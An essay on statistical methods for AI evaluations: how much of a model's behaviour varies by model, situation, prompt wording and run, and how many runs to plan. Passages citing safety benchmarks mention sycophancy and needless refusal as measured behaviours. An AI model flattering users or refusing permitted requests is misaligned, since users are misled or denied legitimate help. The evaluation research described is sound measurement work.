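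The recipe accounts for 49% of the variance between models in average refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Which requests a model refuses, by contrast, depends most on the individual run. Responses to 50 random prompts were enough to identify the right run among 75 in 98% of attempts.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The results weren't identical, because tiny differences in the arithmetic can accumulate during training. The original run and its two repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, barely above the 0.814 for runs with the same recipe but different seeds. So two models trained with the same recipe and seed can still be different individuals.

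It isn't clear how far this applies to leading models. Chang and colleagues' largest models have a billion parameters, and they cite a study of seven-billion-parameter models in which each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours. The effect of sharing a run was slightly weaker at a billion parameters (0.171) than at two smaller sizes (0.204 and 0.211). Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds diverge partway through training and that larger ones then become more alike again, while smaller ones never do. Perhaps the individual run matters less in very large models. Until someone tests this, a researcher who finds that a commercial model is oddly strict about one kind of request shouldn't assume that its developer's data or intentions explain the strictness.

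### Few models, many of them related

Few studies have enough models to estimate how much models differ. Even if a researcher measured five models perfectly, the variance among them could easily be anywhere from 0.12 to 2.8 times the true value. Zhicheng Lin suggests about 20 models for stable estimates and treats results from fewer than five as descriptions of those models only. *GYROval* warns that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have rates of 8% to 12%. Adding situations makes the interaction estimate more precise for the models in the study but doesn't show whether other models would be as idiosyncratic.

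Models also resemble each other because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's outputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three developers correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, averaging 15 models would have cut their bias almost fourfold if their errors had been independent, but in two of the four data sets it didn't cut the bias at all.

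An error that all the models share goes into the situation effect, so similarity of this kind doesn't by itself distort the estimate of the interaction. The problem arises when some models share more error than others. Suppose the interaction variance among all models is 0.15, of which 0.05 is shared within each family. If every model in a study comes from one family, the shared part moves them all in the same direction and becomes part of the estimated situation effect, so the estimated interaction variance is 0.10.

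The evidence on families is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that read both images and text, and found that their results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. It calculates that the 17 models are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That figure is appropriate for voting but overstates the problem for an interaction, because much of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for all the models. Among the 15 small models that made numerical estimates, pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. A researcher who has several models from each of several families should include a family term, though it may be close to zero.

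It is also unclear which population the models represent. Five well-known models could represent the models people use this month, every model anyone has released, or every model that current methods could produce. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare runs, because three runs of one recipe are a fair sample of the runs that recipe would produce.

### *Safety Under Scaffolding*

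*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) illustrates how little a study can establish with only a few models, however many responses it collects. It tested six models on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. The models are the persons, the benchmarks are the situations and the scaffolds are a further facet. Each test item ran roughly once per model and scaffold, so the many items in a benchmark serve as the replications in place of reruns.

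Gringras left Gemini 3 Pro out of the main reliability analysis because it had no usable sycophancy results, leaving five models and 80 cells. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the variance, so a model that is safer than the others on one benchmark may well be less safe on another. Lasting differences in overall safety were small, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points.

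The generalizability coefficient of a model's overall safety score was 0.251, meaning that fresh benchmarks and scaffolds would reproduce about a quarter of the variance in these scores. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything from useless to very good. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the five models 10,000 times. Five models allow only 126 different samples, and 96% of random resamples include some model more than once, so the interval is only approximate. Zhicheng Lin recommends such resampling as a check, not as a remedy for a small number of models.

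Other reasonable analyses gave quite different coefficients. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, including all six models by REML gave 0.37, and using the data before exclusions gave 0.00. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to deploy a model based on a single safety score. The study supports this sensible advice, though it shows that the score's reliability is unknown rather than low.

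Whether an effect counts as person-by-situation interaction also depends on how the person is defined. On the sycophancy benchmark, a scaffold called map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. This difference is part of the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark if the person is the bare model, but it is ordinary person-by-situation interaction if the person is the model together with its scaffold. The second definition turns six models into 24 persons, but these still come from only six sets of weights. Map-reduce also splits up each question and usually drops the multiple-choice options from the pieces, so some of the apparent difference between persons is a difference in what the model had to answer.

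### Fixed or random models

Gringras treats models as random, and Kriegmair and Wulff do the same with their word ratings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats them as fixed, so it advises researchers to combine several models or report how the result changes from model to model.

The choice matters most for conclusions about situations. Suppose four models rate speeches and funerals 100 times each, with the same variances as before. The standard error of the average difference between funerals and speeches is 0.05 for these four models but 0.28 for models in general, because another four models would have different interactions.

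Fixed effects are right for a company choosing between four products or a regulator examining named systems. Random effects suit claims about models nobody has tested yet. Random effects assume that the tested models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the researcher has no reason to expect any one of them to differ from the rest in a particular way. Training runs with different seeds meet this condition almost perfectly, but products of different sizes from a few developers meet it poorly, and adding size and developer to the equation helps only if there are enough models.

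With a handful of models, it makes sense to fit both versions. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with six models, and its main findings kept their direction and significance. The paper limits its conclusions to those six and calls its variance estimates "indicative rather than precise". A random-effects version also has to include `(1 | model:situation)`. Without that term, the standard error in the example would stay close to 0.05, even with model entered as a random effect.

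### Personas as persons

Writing thousands of personas doesn't solve the shortage of models, because they all run on the same weights and the researchers decide how much the personas differ. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu and colleagues set each of five personality traits to low, medium or high, which gives 243 personas, and added a control without instructions. A large person share in such a study mainly shows that the model follows its instructions. The interaction describes how that model portrays, say, an anxious introvert after a divorce. Yu and colleagues averaged five independent trials for each system's neutral baseline and found very little variation. The baseline is therefore reliable, but this doesn't show that the shifts in each context would recur.

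A persona can also be part of the situation. In *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, AI models play four invented users. The user's character accounted for 3.1% of the random-effect variance and the run for 17.9%. The study had planned to call the character's effect negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. The ratio was about 20%, so *CoMPASS* reports a minor effect and cautions that the estimate rests on only four characters.

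Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, instead look for the person inside a single 8-billion-parameter model. They identify internal features that are active in, for example, conscientious responses to a situation but seldom in careless ones. They then strengthen or weaken these features and measure the model's choices in a separate set of situations. An interaction would mean that the same adjustment has different effects in different situations. Their trait score averages over the situations, so it shows only a general shift.

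Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that context should be part of the person. On their account, someone may be an employee in one setting and a parent in another, and the active identity shapes behaviour. They compared simulations with posts by 1,667 Reddit users, who had each written three posts in different forums. Stable differences between people made up about 1% of the variance in the real posts. In the simulations, they made up 91% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a fixed persona, 80% when the (otherwise identical) version also mentioned the context, and 29% when the simulation chose an identity to suit each person and context.

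They also prove that, under two assumptions, a fixed persona can't reproduce the reactions that set an individual apart from similar people. The model may still respond to a combination of persona and situation in the same distinctive way on every run. That would be a real interaction, but it would reflect how the model portrays people who fit the description, not the individual the persona represents.

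In the Reddit test, no version tracked individual reactions. The correlations with the real users' remainders averaged 0.026, 0.025 and 0.004. But the real data have only one post per person and forum, so those remainders mix interaction with noise. If they are mostly noise, even an excellent simulation would have a correlation near zero. The tiny share for stable differences between people is also ambiguous, because automatic scores of single posts may be very noisy. Harry and Feng's measure of interaction variance includes noise in the simulations as well. Running each simulated person several times in each forum would remove that noise, but the real users' posts can't be rerun.

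## How many runs, situations and models to use

Two runs per cell are enough in principle to separate the interaction from the noise, but the estimates are very rough. In the earlier design with four models and six situations, the interaction variance is 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.60. With two runs per cell, the standard error of the estimated interaction variance is 0.19, which is larger than the variance itself. About one study in five would produce an estimate of zero or less. Five runs reduce the standard error to 0.10, and twenty reduce it to 0.07. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.05, because the study would still have only 24 cells.

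These figures come from a formula for the sampling variance of the estimate. For $a$ models, $b$ situations and $n$ runs per cell, with normally distributed effects, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\sigma}^2_I) = \frac{2}{n^2}\left[\frac{(\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_I)^2}{(a-1)(b-1)} + \frac{\sigma^4_e}{ab(n-1)}\right]$$

The left term in the brackets is the uncertainty in the interaction mean square, and the right term is the uncertainty in the within-cell mean square. King's *Variances of Classicial Variance Component Estimators* covers crossed and nested designs with three factors.

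### The best number of runs for a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher can afford $N$ runs in total. More runs per cell then mean fewer cells. If there are many models and many situations, $(a-1)(b-1)$ is nearly the same as $ab$, which equals $N/n$. Writing $r$ for the ratio of noise variance to interaction variance, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\sigma}^2_I) \approx \frac{2\sigma^4_I}{N}\left[n + 2r + \frac{r^2}{n-1}\right]$$

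The $n$ in the brackets is the price of having fewer cells, and the last term is the price of measuring the noise badly. Their sum is smallest when $(n-1)^2 = r^2$, so the best number of runs per cell is

$$n = 1 + r = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_I}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.60/0.15 = 4 and the best number is 5. This table shows what happens to a budget of 1,200 runs:

| Runs per cell | Cells | Relative variance of the estimate | Standard error |
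|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 1.63 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 240 | 1.06 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 120 | 1.24 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 60 | 1.80 | 0.033 |

(A relative variance of 1 is what the researcher would get for the noise variance if she spent all 1,200 runs on one cell.)

The exact number of runs matters little near the optimum. If $r$ is really 4, she will use three runs if she guesses 2 and nine if she guesses 8, and either choice raises the sampling variance by only 12%. If the noise variance is smaller than the interaction variance, the rule gives fewer than two runs, but she should still use two.

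Five runs are less clearly the best choice when there are few situations. With 120 runs split across four models, the standard error is 0.10 for both ten situations with three runs each and six situations with five runs each. It is 0.12 for three situations with ten runs each.

The same algebra gives a sample size. If she wants the standard error to be a fraction $h$ of the interaction variance, and uses the best number of runs per cell, she needs about

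$$N \approx \frac{2(1+4r)}{h^2}$$

runs. For a standard error of 20%, or 0.03 in the example, that is 850. The true number is somewhat higher because the model and situation averages use up degrees of freedom. Ten models, twenty situations and five runs, or 1,000 runs in all, would be enough. Four models would need 58 situations for the same nominal precision, and she would still know little about how idiosyncratic other models are.

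The rule for the number of runs also works for the number of wordings. In the example with several wordings, the interaction variance was 0.05, reactions to wording contributed 0.10 and noise contributed 0.60. The variance of a single run of a new wording around the cell's true value is therefore 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. If writing new wordings takes no effort, the best number is 1 + 0.70/0.05 = 15, each run once. The researcher would have to rerun some of them to find out how much of the 0.70 is noise.

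### Measuring one model's profile

The fixed-budget rule is for estimating how large interactions are in general. Someone who wants to know Model A's own profile, meaning the situations in which it is more or less anxious than the averages predict, needs accurate estimates for Model A's individual cells. If she already knows the averages well, the reliability of a cell's interaction effect, $\rho$, equals the shrinkage factor $k$ for single cells. It is 0.20 with one run, 0.56 with five and 0.80 with sixteen. Solving for the number of runs gives

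$$n = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_I}$$

so a reliability of 0.90 takes 36 runs. Five runs per cell, the best choice for the variance component, would leave 44% of the variance in Model A's measured profile to chance.

She can run Model A sixteen times per situation and the other models two or three times each. The other models only supply the situation averages, and averaging over enough models cancels most of their noise.

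### Decision studies

In generalizability theory, a G (generalizability) study estimates the variance components, and a D (decision) study then uses them to plan a new design. In the D study, the researcher divides each component of error by the number of conditions that the new design would average over. This requires no new data, so the researcher can compare hundreds of designs before running any of them.

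Brennan works through this with the imaginary writing test. His variances include 0.25 for students, 0.15 for student by prompt, 0.04 for student by rater, and 0.12 for the three-way interaction with remaining error. With three prompts and two raters, the error in students' relative standing is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = .74. Doubling the raters would raise the coefficient to .78, while doubling the prompts would raise it to .82. With only three prompts, even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise it above .83, because the 0.15/3 would remain.

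Runs of a language model have the same limitation as Brennan's raters. Hung's formula for the generalizability coefficient of a model's profile also works with wordings in place of instruments, if the averages are known. With the variances from the example with several wordings, it gives:

| Wordings per situation | 1 run of each | 5 runs of each | 20 runs of each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
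| 1 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With the same number of calls, running one wording twenty times gives 0.28, while running twenty wordings once each gives 0.59. Hung's projections for instruments follow the same pattern.

The coefficient also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, reworks Brennan's example for a tester who will always use the same three prompts. A student's knack for those prompts then counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient rises from .74 to .88. Similarly, if a company's product always sends the same funeral prompt, the model's reaction to its exact wording is part of what the company wants to know. Sixteen runs then give a reliability of 0.80, but that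 figure doesn't apply to conclusions about funerals in general.

Most D studies of AI systems so far have been about average scores, but they also find that reruns soon stop helping. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects the precision of 360 designs for a safety benchmark in which AI judges rate 141 responses. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would take 120 times as many calls as the original design and remove only another 5%. On a general-knowledge test with known answers, repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the same budget as a D study recommended.

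Adding models makes the estimates of the variance components more precise, but it doesn't raise the coefficient, because the models are what the study measures and the formula doesn't divide any variance component by their number. Gringras projects that going from four scaffolds and four benchmarks to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient for overall safety from 0.25 to 0.51. But the interval around the 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.879, so the projection is little more than a guess.

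A D study also needs a separate variance component for each thing it varies. Żatuchin's simpler fit implies a reliability of .96 for a cell's average over five runs, so five runs are enough. The fit can't show whether more models would help, because it doesn't separate the interaction from differences between questions.

For designs with many facets, *The optimum allocation of measurements in balanced random effects models* (1991) combines algebra with a numerical search to find the best design for a given budget. Today it is usually easier to compute the coefficient for every combination within the budget.

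### Expensive situations and expensive runs

The fixed-budget rule assumes that every run costs the same and that new situations cost nothing. In practice, someone has to write and check each situation. If preparing a cell costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs in the example rises from five to about eleven. Because every model uses the same situations, with four models the best number is about eleven when a situation costs as much as forty runs.

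Zhou and colleagues derive a similar rule for a model's average score on programming problems. The best number of runs per problem is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{variance between problems}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a problem}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

On one benchmark, the variance between runs of the same problem was about 0.28 times the variance between problems, so five runs per problem would be best only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. Even unlimited runs per problem would narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. When new problems are free, running each problem once gives the most precise estimate of the average. But one run per problem can't separate the interaction from noise, so a study that estimates both the average and the interaction has to accept a less precise average.

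Long agent tasks can make the runs themselves expensive. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times per question but could afford only 8 runs for an agent that does extended research on the web. If a study mixes such tasks with short questions, equal numbers of runs are wasteful. For a given total cost, the noise left in the cell averages is smallest when the number of runs is proportional to

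$$\frac{\text{noise standard deviation in the cell}}{\sqrt{\text{cost of one run in the cell}}}$$

An agent task that costs a hundred times as much as a question and is equally noisy should get a tenth as many runs, say two instead of twenty. Each cell needs at least two runs. Because the number of runs differs between cells, the analysis should subtract each cell's own noise.

### Pilots and partial replication

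All of these rules require variances that the researcher doesn't know beforehand. A pilot with two or three runs per cell, on a sample of the models and situations, gives a first estimate. Zhou and colleagues tested this by drawing random halves of their problems. Two runs always gave a positive estimate of the variance between problems, but the 95% interval for the ratio of noise to that variance had a median width of 0.54, when the ratio was about 0.34. With five runs, the median width fell to 0.33. An interval that wide is too imprecise for a finding but good enough for planning, since the best number of runs doesn't need to be exact. The pilot should vary wordings as well as runs, because otherwise the D study will only have an estimate of the noise to work from.

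Mustahsan and colleagues recommend far more runs, about 8 to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They chose these numbers because the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance that lies between questions, fell as they added runs and then levelled off. For GPT-5 on the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, it was 0.686 with two runs, 0.658 with four and 0.629 with 64. However, their formula uses the variance of the question averages without subtracting the noise that remains in them. If the 64-run figure is right, this omission alone would raise the estimate to 0.69 with two runs and 0.66 with four, almost exactly what they found. With the subtraction, an estimate from two runs would be about right on average, though still imprecise.

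A researcher can also rerun only some of the cells. Suppose she has one run in each of 600 cells from an earlier study. Rerunning 100 of them once would give a standard error of about 0.07 for the interaction variance, rerunning 300 would give 0.04, and rerunning all 600 would give 0.03. A mixed model fitted by REML handles such data with no change to the formula. Rerunning some cells can improve a study that ran every cell once without many extra runs, but it is a poor plan for a new study. With 100 reruns, the total is 700 runs, and using those 700 as five runs in each of 140 cells would have given a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.07.

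She should choose the cells at random, spread over all the models and situations. If she picks the cells with surprising results, many will be surprising because of unusually large noise, and she will overestimate the noise in the other cells.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's average score by dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. With 1,100 outputs per configuration on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Because the method is designed for averages, the same allocation wouldn't necessarily be good for estimating interactions.

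### What to report

Readers need the number of models, situations and wordings, and the number of usable runs per cell, including the smallest number if cells differ. They also need the exact model versions, dates, prompts and decoding settings, or a note that the provider didn't allow a choice of settings. Mustahsan and colleagues propose putting much of this on a standard card, along with the scoring rules and how the researchers generated the seeds.

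A report should give every variance component in the original units, with an interval, and not only as a percentage. A reader who knows that the interaction variance is 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.60 can work out how many runs a follow-up needs. An interaction share of 15% isn't enough for that without the noise share, and the share can differ between studies just because one used more varied situations. If an estimate was negative, the report should give the negative number as well as the zero that replaced it.

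The report should also state which sources of variation an interval covers. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, the published intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Messing found that these intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also covered variation from the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, all 16 pairs overlapped. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models for benchmarks, partly because decomposing the variance shows evaluators how much of it comes from each source.

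Publishing the score of every run, with its model, situation, wording and time, takes little extra work. Other researchers can then fit a different equation or find an interaction term that the original analysis left out.

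## How large the interaction is and whether it predicts new behaviour

Studies that run each prompt several times have found interactions of very different sizes, partly because they measured different things: ratings of words, ideas for using a plastic bottle, and correct answers to test questions.

### Ratings of words

In Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, an average of 32.1% of the variance came from differences between words that the ten models agreed on. The interaction between model and word made up 16.9%. The other 51% came from run-to-run noise and average differences between models.

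The interaction's share of the variance differed widely between scales. It was 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word is, 22.6% for how exciting it is, an average of 14.3% for how strongly people experience it through each of five senses, and 4.8% for how positive it is.

Almost every scale had a single prompt template in which only the word changed, so these shares include the models' reactions to the template. The gender template, for example, defines a masculine word as one linked to male behaviour. If one model took this to mean things that men do and another took it to mean anything people associate with men, they would disagree about "beard" on every run.

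The positivity scale was an exception. Kriegmair and Wulff asked how positive the word was in one prompt and how negative it was in another, then subtracted the second rating from the first. Combining two prompts dilutes a reaction to either one, which may partly explain why this scale had the smallest interaction. The models probably also agree more about whether a word is pleasant than about whether it is masculine.

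The excitement template may have caused a different problem, because its scale runs from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. A model that reversed the scale would give "explosion" an 8 and "pillow" a 2. Its average rating could still look normal, so the analysis would count the mistake as interaction.

Kriegmair and Wulff call the interaction "machine individuality" and say that response biases can't explain it. Separating out each model's average removes one such bias, a tendency to rate everything high. A preference for the ends of the scale remains, because it pushes high ratings up and low ratings down without necessarily changing the average. If models differ in how widely they spread their ratings, with a standard deviation equal to 30% of the typical spread, this alone would produce an interaction of about 3% of the variance (0.3² × 32.1%).

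### Ideas for using a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues asked their 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted them. With 100 runs of each prompt, they could separate the interaction from the noise:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
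| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Between runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |
| Interaction and noise combined | 22.63% | 44.53% |

(The 10.83% is what remains after subtracting the three published shares from 100%.)

With one run per cell, 22.6% of the variance in originality would have looked like interaction, and about half of that would have recurred in repeated runs. For the number of ideas, 44.5% would have looked like interaction, but only a quarter of that would have recurred. Single runs would therefore have made the interaction for the number of ideas look about twice as large as the one for originality, when it is slightly smaller.

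*Measure what Matters* (2025) gave personas a situational judgment test, which describes a situation and asks for a response. Personas accounted for 3.75% of the variance and scenarios for 38.93%. The other 57% contains both interaction and noise, which the paper does not separate, and the results for plastic bottles suggest that guessing the proportions would be unwise.

The noise in the number of ideas comes mostly from a few models. According to the published standard deviations, GPT 5.1 contributes 61% of the noise variance, and two versions of Qwen 3 235B contribute another 32%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, GPT 5.1 listed 248 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 188. Mistral Nemo's standard deviation was below 3 for every prompt. Analysing the logarithm of the count would give the less variable models more influence and could produce quite different shares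 of variance.

All ten prompts set the same task, so their interaction with the models could be a reaction to situations or to wordings. Five of them differ mainly in form: the basic instruction, a paraphrase, a version with a formatting rule, a reordered version and one full of spelling mistakes. The other five give the model an example, suggest ways to search for ideas, warn against generic answers, ask for step-by-step thinking, or tell the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The interaction variance, calculated from the published averages for originality, is about seven times as large in the second group as in the first, so most of the 12.07% isn't a reaction to trivial rewording.

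Removing the prompt about the most creative person would roughly halve the interaction variance. Grok 4.1 scored 4.39 on that prompt, the highest of any model and 0.41 more than the averages predict, but came eleventh out of twelve when asked to think step by step. Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so nobody knows whether Grok would respond the same way to a question about bricks, let alone to a task that isn't creative.

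### Correct answers on benchmarks

Wang's comparisons of pairs of models on many benchmarks contain an interaction, though he doesn't call it one. He splits the variance in the difference between two models' scores into prediction noise, which varies from run to run, and data noise, which comes from drawing new questions.

In the basic model, Model A's expected score on question $s$ is $m + P_A + S_s + I_{As}$. Subtracting Model B's expected score removes the overall mean and the question's general difficulty:

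$$E[y_{As}] - E[y_{Bs}] = P_A - P_B + I_{As} - I_{Bs}$$

The difference between $P_A$ and $P_B$ is the same for every question, so only the interactions vary. If they are independent and equally variable, then

$$\text{Var}_s\big(E[y_{As}] - E[y_{Bs}]\big) = 2\sigma^2_I$$

The paired data variance is therefore twice the interaction variance. This factor of two is an average over all the pairs in a study, and a particular pair of models may be more or less alike. Subtracting one noisy answer from another likewise gives a paired prediction variance of $2\sigma^2_e$, so the ratio of paired prediction variance to paired data variance equals the ratio of noise variance to interaction variance.

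Wang found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. One can infer from this that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the interaction on these benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data standard error was typically less than half of the prediction standard error, so the interaction made up less than a fifth of the variance that single runs would have left unexplained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers reduced a typical paired standard error from 4 percentage points to 1 or 2, so the interaction's share was between 6% and 25%. On the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the share was under 3% for two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint and were then trained differently.

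Wang's data page lists an even smaller interaction share for 150 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The paired standard error is 1.9 percentage points in total and 0.22 for data noise alone, so the interaction would be about 1% of the remainder. However, Wang describes this benchmark's leaderboard data as single answers, which can't separate the interaction from noise.

These interactions are probably small because the questions have right answers. Models that learn from similar data tend to find the same questions hard, as Wang points out, but they can differ on how masculine a word is. Wang also plotted only pairs of models with similar accuracy. Pairs with very different abilities might show larger interactions, since the stronger model's advantage has to shrink on questions that both find easy.

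The shares also depend on temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about reading computer code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but their total was about the same. Lowering the temperature had mostly turned noise into interaction. (The earlier example with two models near 50% shows how this happens.)

Wang predicted the total variance quite accurately from a theory with no interaction. The theory assumes that two models with the same average accuracy, $p$, also have the same chance of answering each question correctly. With a suitable distribution of these chances, the variance of the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)$. The prediction usually held even at low temperatures, where the interaction was larger than the noise. A researcher with one answer per question would have found that the theory fits and might have wrongly concluded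 that the models don't differ in which questions are hard for them.

He also tested subtracting noise on real answers. For a pair of models with five answers to each MATH500 question, the variance components had a typical error of 70% without this step, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### From one cell to a new situation

A cell's estimated interaction predicts how far the same model will deviate from the averages on the same prompt. In the originality data, a single run's deviation has a reliability of 0.53, and averaging about eight runs would raise it to 0.90. For the number of ideas, a single run has a reliability of 0.24, and reaching 0.90 would take about 28 runs. The prediction may not hold if the question is asked differently, since most of the differences between models' preferences in Hung's study changed with the instrument.

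A new situation is harder to predict because no model has been measured in it. Suppose a researcher has measured several models' anxiety about speeches, first dates and funerals, and wants to forecast their anxiety about job interviews. She can use each model's average, but without interview data, the shrunken estimate of each model's interaction with that situation is zero. To do better, she needs a reason to expect interviews to resemble speeches more than funerals.

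She can find one by scoring every situation on features that might matter, such as whether someone is judging the speaker's performance. The interaction then splits in two:

$$I_{ps} = b_p z_s + U_{ps}$$

Here $z_s$ is the situation's score on the feature, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The slope $b_p$ is how much more strongly model $p$ reacts to the feature than the average model does, and $U_{ps}$ is the part of the interaction that the feature doesn't explain. In lme4, the formula is:

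```
lmer(score ~ 1 + judged + (1 + judged | model) + (1 | situation) +
       (1 | model:situation), data = runs)
```

The first `judged` estimates the average reaction to being judged. The term `(1 + judged | model)` gives each model its own average and its own slope, called a random slope.

Only the models' slopes on the situation feature help predict their behaviour in new situations. If the slopes contributed 0.06 of an interaction variance of 0.15, a researcher who knew them exactly could forecast 40% of the interaction variance in untested situations. With six situations and five runs per cell, errors in estimating the slopes would reduce this to roughly 25%. Using twenty situations would raise it to 34%, while unlimited runs of the original six would raise it only to 32%. If the feature were unrelated to the models' differences, the slopes would not help predict new behaviour, however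 large the interaction was.

To test whether the interaction predicts new behaviour, a researcher has to leave some situations out of the analysis and then forecast how the models behave in them. She has to leave out every run and wording of those situations. If she leaves out random runs instead, the analysis will still include other runs from the same cells, and she will only be testing whether the same prompt gives the same result.

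She should also compare her forecast with one that uses only the averages. In the plastic bottle data, model and prompt averages together account for 77% of the variance in originality, so a forecast could score well without predicting any interaction. With five runs per cell, the cell averages are still noisy enough that even a forecast that got every true interaction right would explain only 56% of the variance in the deviations.

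*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tests forecasts for new models. It fits a line relating the rate of a behaviour in one domain to its rate in another, then applies that line to models left out of the fit. In 50 tests on unsafe responses, the median R² was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In seven of the tests, guessing the left-out models' average for every model would have been more accurate. The forecasts are useful, but they rely on tendencies that carry over from one domain to another in much the same way for all models, so they don't predict what is peculiar to one model in one domain.

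### Why psychologists found interactions hard to use

In humans, the interaction can be very large. Lakey cites a meta-analysis in which interaction accounted for 62% of the variance in how supportive people find others, meaning that a friend who comforts one person may do little for another. In the 1960s, Endler and Hunt found an interaction larger than the person effect. Yet according to Lakey, research has repeatedly stalled after a few studies showed that the interaction was large.

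One obstacle is that a person's interaction is a profile of scores, one for each situation. In the table of anxiety scores at the start, Person 1's interactions are +0.89, −1.78 and +0.89, which average zero. A researcher can't meaningfully correlate these three numbers with Person 1's single score for conscientiousness, and instead has to measure the other characteristic in the same situations and compare the two profiles. In two laboratory studies that Lakey describes, people had several conversations with the same partners. Partners who put someone in an unusually good mood also struck that person as unusually supportive.

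Another obstacle is the amount of detail. Ten people in ten situations have 100 interactions, so a researcher wants to sort them into a few types. Depression researchers predicted that dependent people would react badly to trouble in relationships and self-critical people to failures at work. Early results were promising but didn't replicate well. Lakey uses invented data to show how such a study can miss an interaction completely. He arranges the same numbers in two ways. Sorting people and events into types captures the whole interaction in one arrangement and none of it in the other. Similarly, a comparison of AI developers across broad topics could show no interaction even if individual models differ greatly on individual prompts.

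To predict how a person will respond to situations they have never met, Lakey suggests the same approach as random slopes. In two studies, he and Catherine Lutz gave participants descriptions of the personalities of over 100 people and asked how supportive each would be. They fitted a separate regression for each participant. One participant might weight agreeableness heavily and another might ignore it, so they would disagree about how supportive an agreeable stranger would be. Applying a participant's weights to a new description predicts how supportive that participant would find the person described.

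Lakey expects such forecasts to be imprecise because people disagree about which features someone has. Agreement between observers accounts for only about 30% of the variance in ratings of someone's personality. If the participant finds the stranger disagreeable, the forecast fails even if the weights are right.

AI models can respond to hundreds of situations without fatigue, so fitting a separate regression for each model is practical. Researchers can also write a situation's features into the prompt, for example by giving the speaker an audience of five or five hundred. They then know the audience size exactly, but they can't be sure that every model uses this information.

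A brief sample of the new situation may predict behaviour better than any set of features. In another study that Lakey describes, students rated short videos of several instructors at the start of a semester, then heard an hour-long lecture from each. Their ratings of the videos predicted which instructors a particular student would find unusually effective. The equivalent for AI models would be to run a few short versions of an expensive task before running the full task.

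### Predicting ratings on another scale

Kriegmair and Wulff used each model's interactions on 13 of the scales to predict its interactions on the fourteenth. They then made the same prediction from another model's interactions. They fitted each regression on four-fifths of the words and tested it on the remaining fifth.

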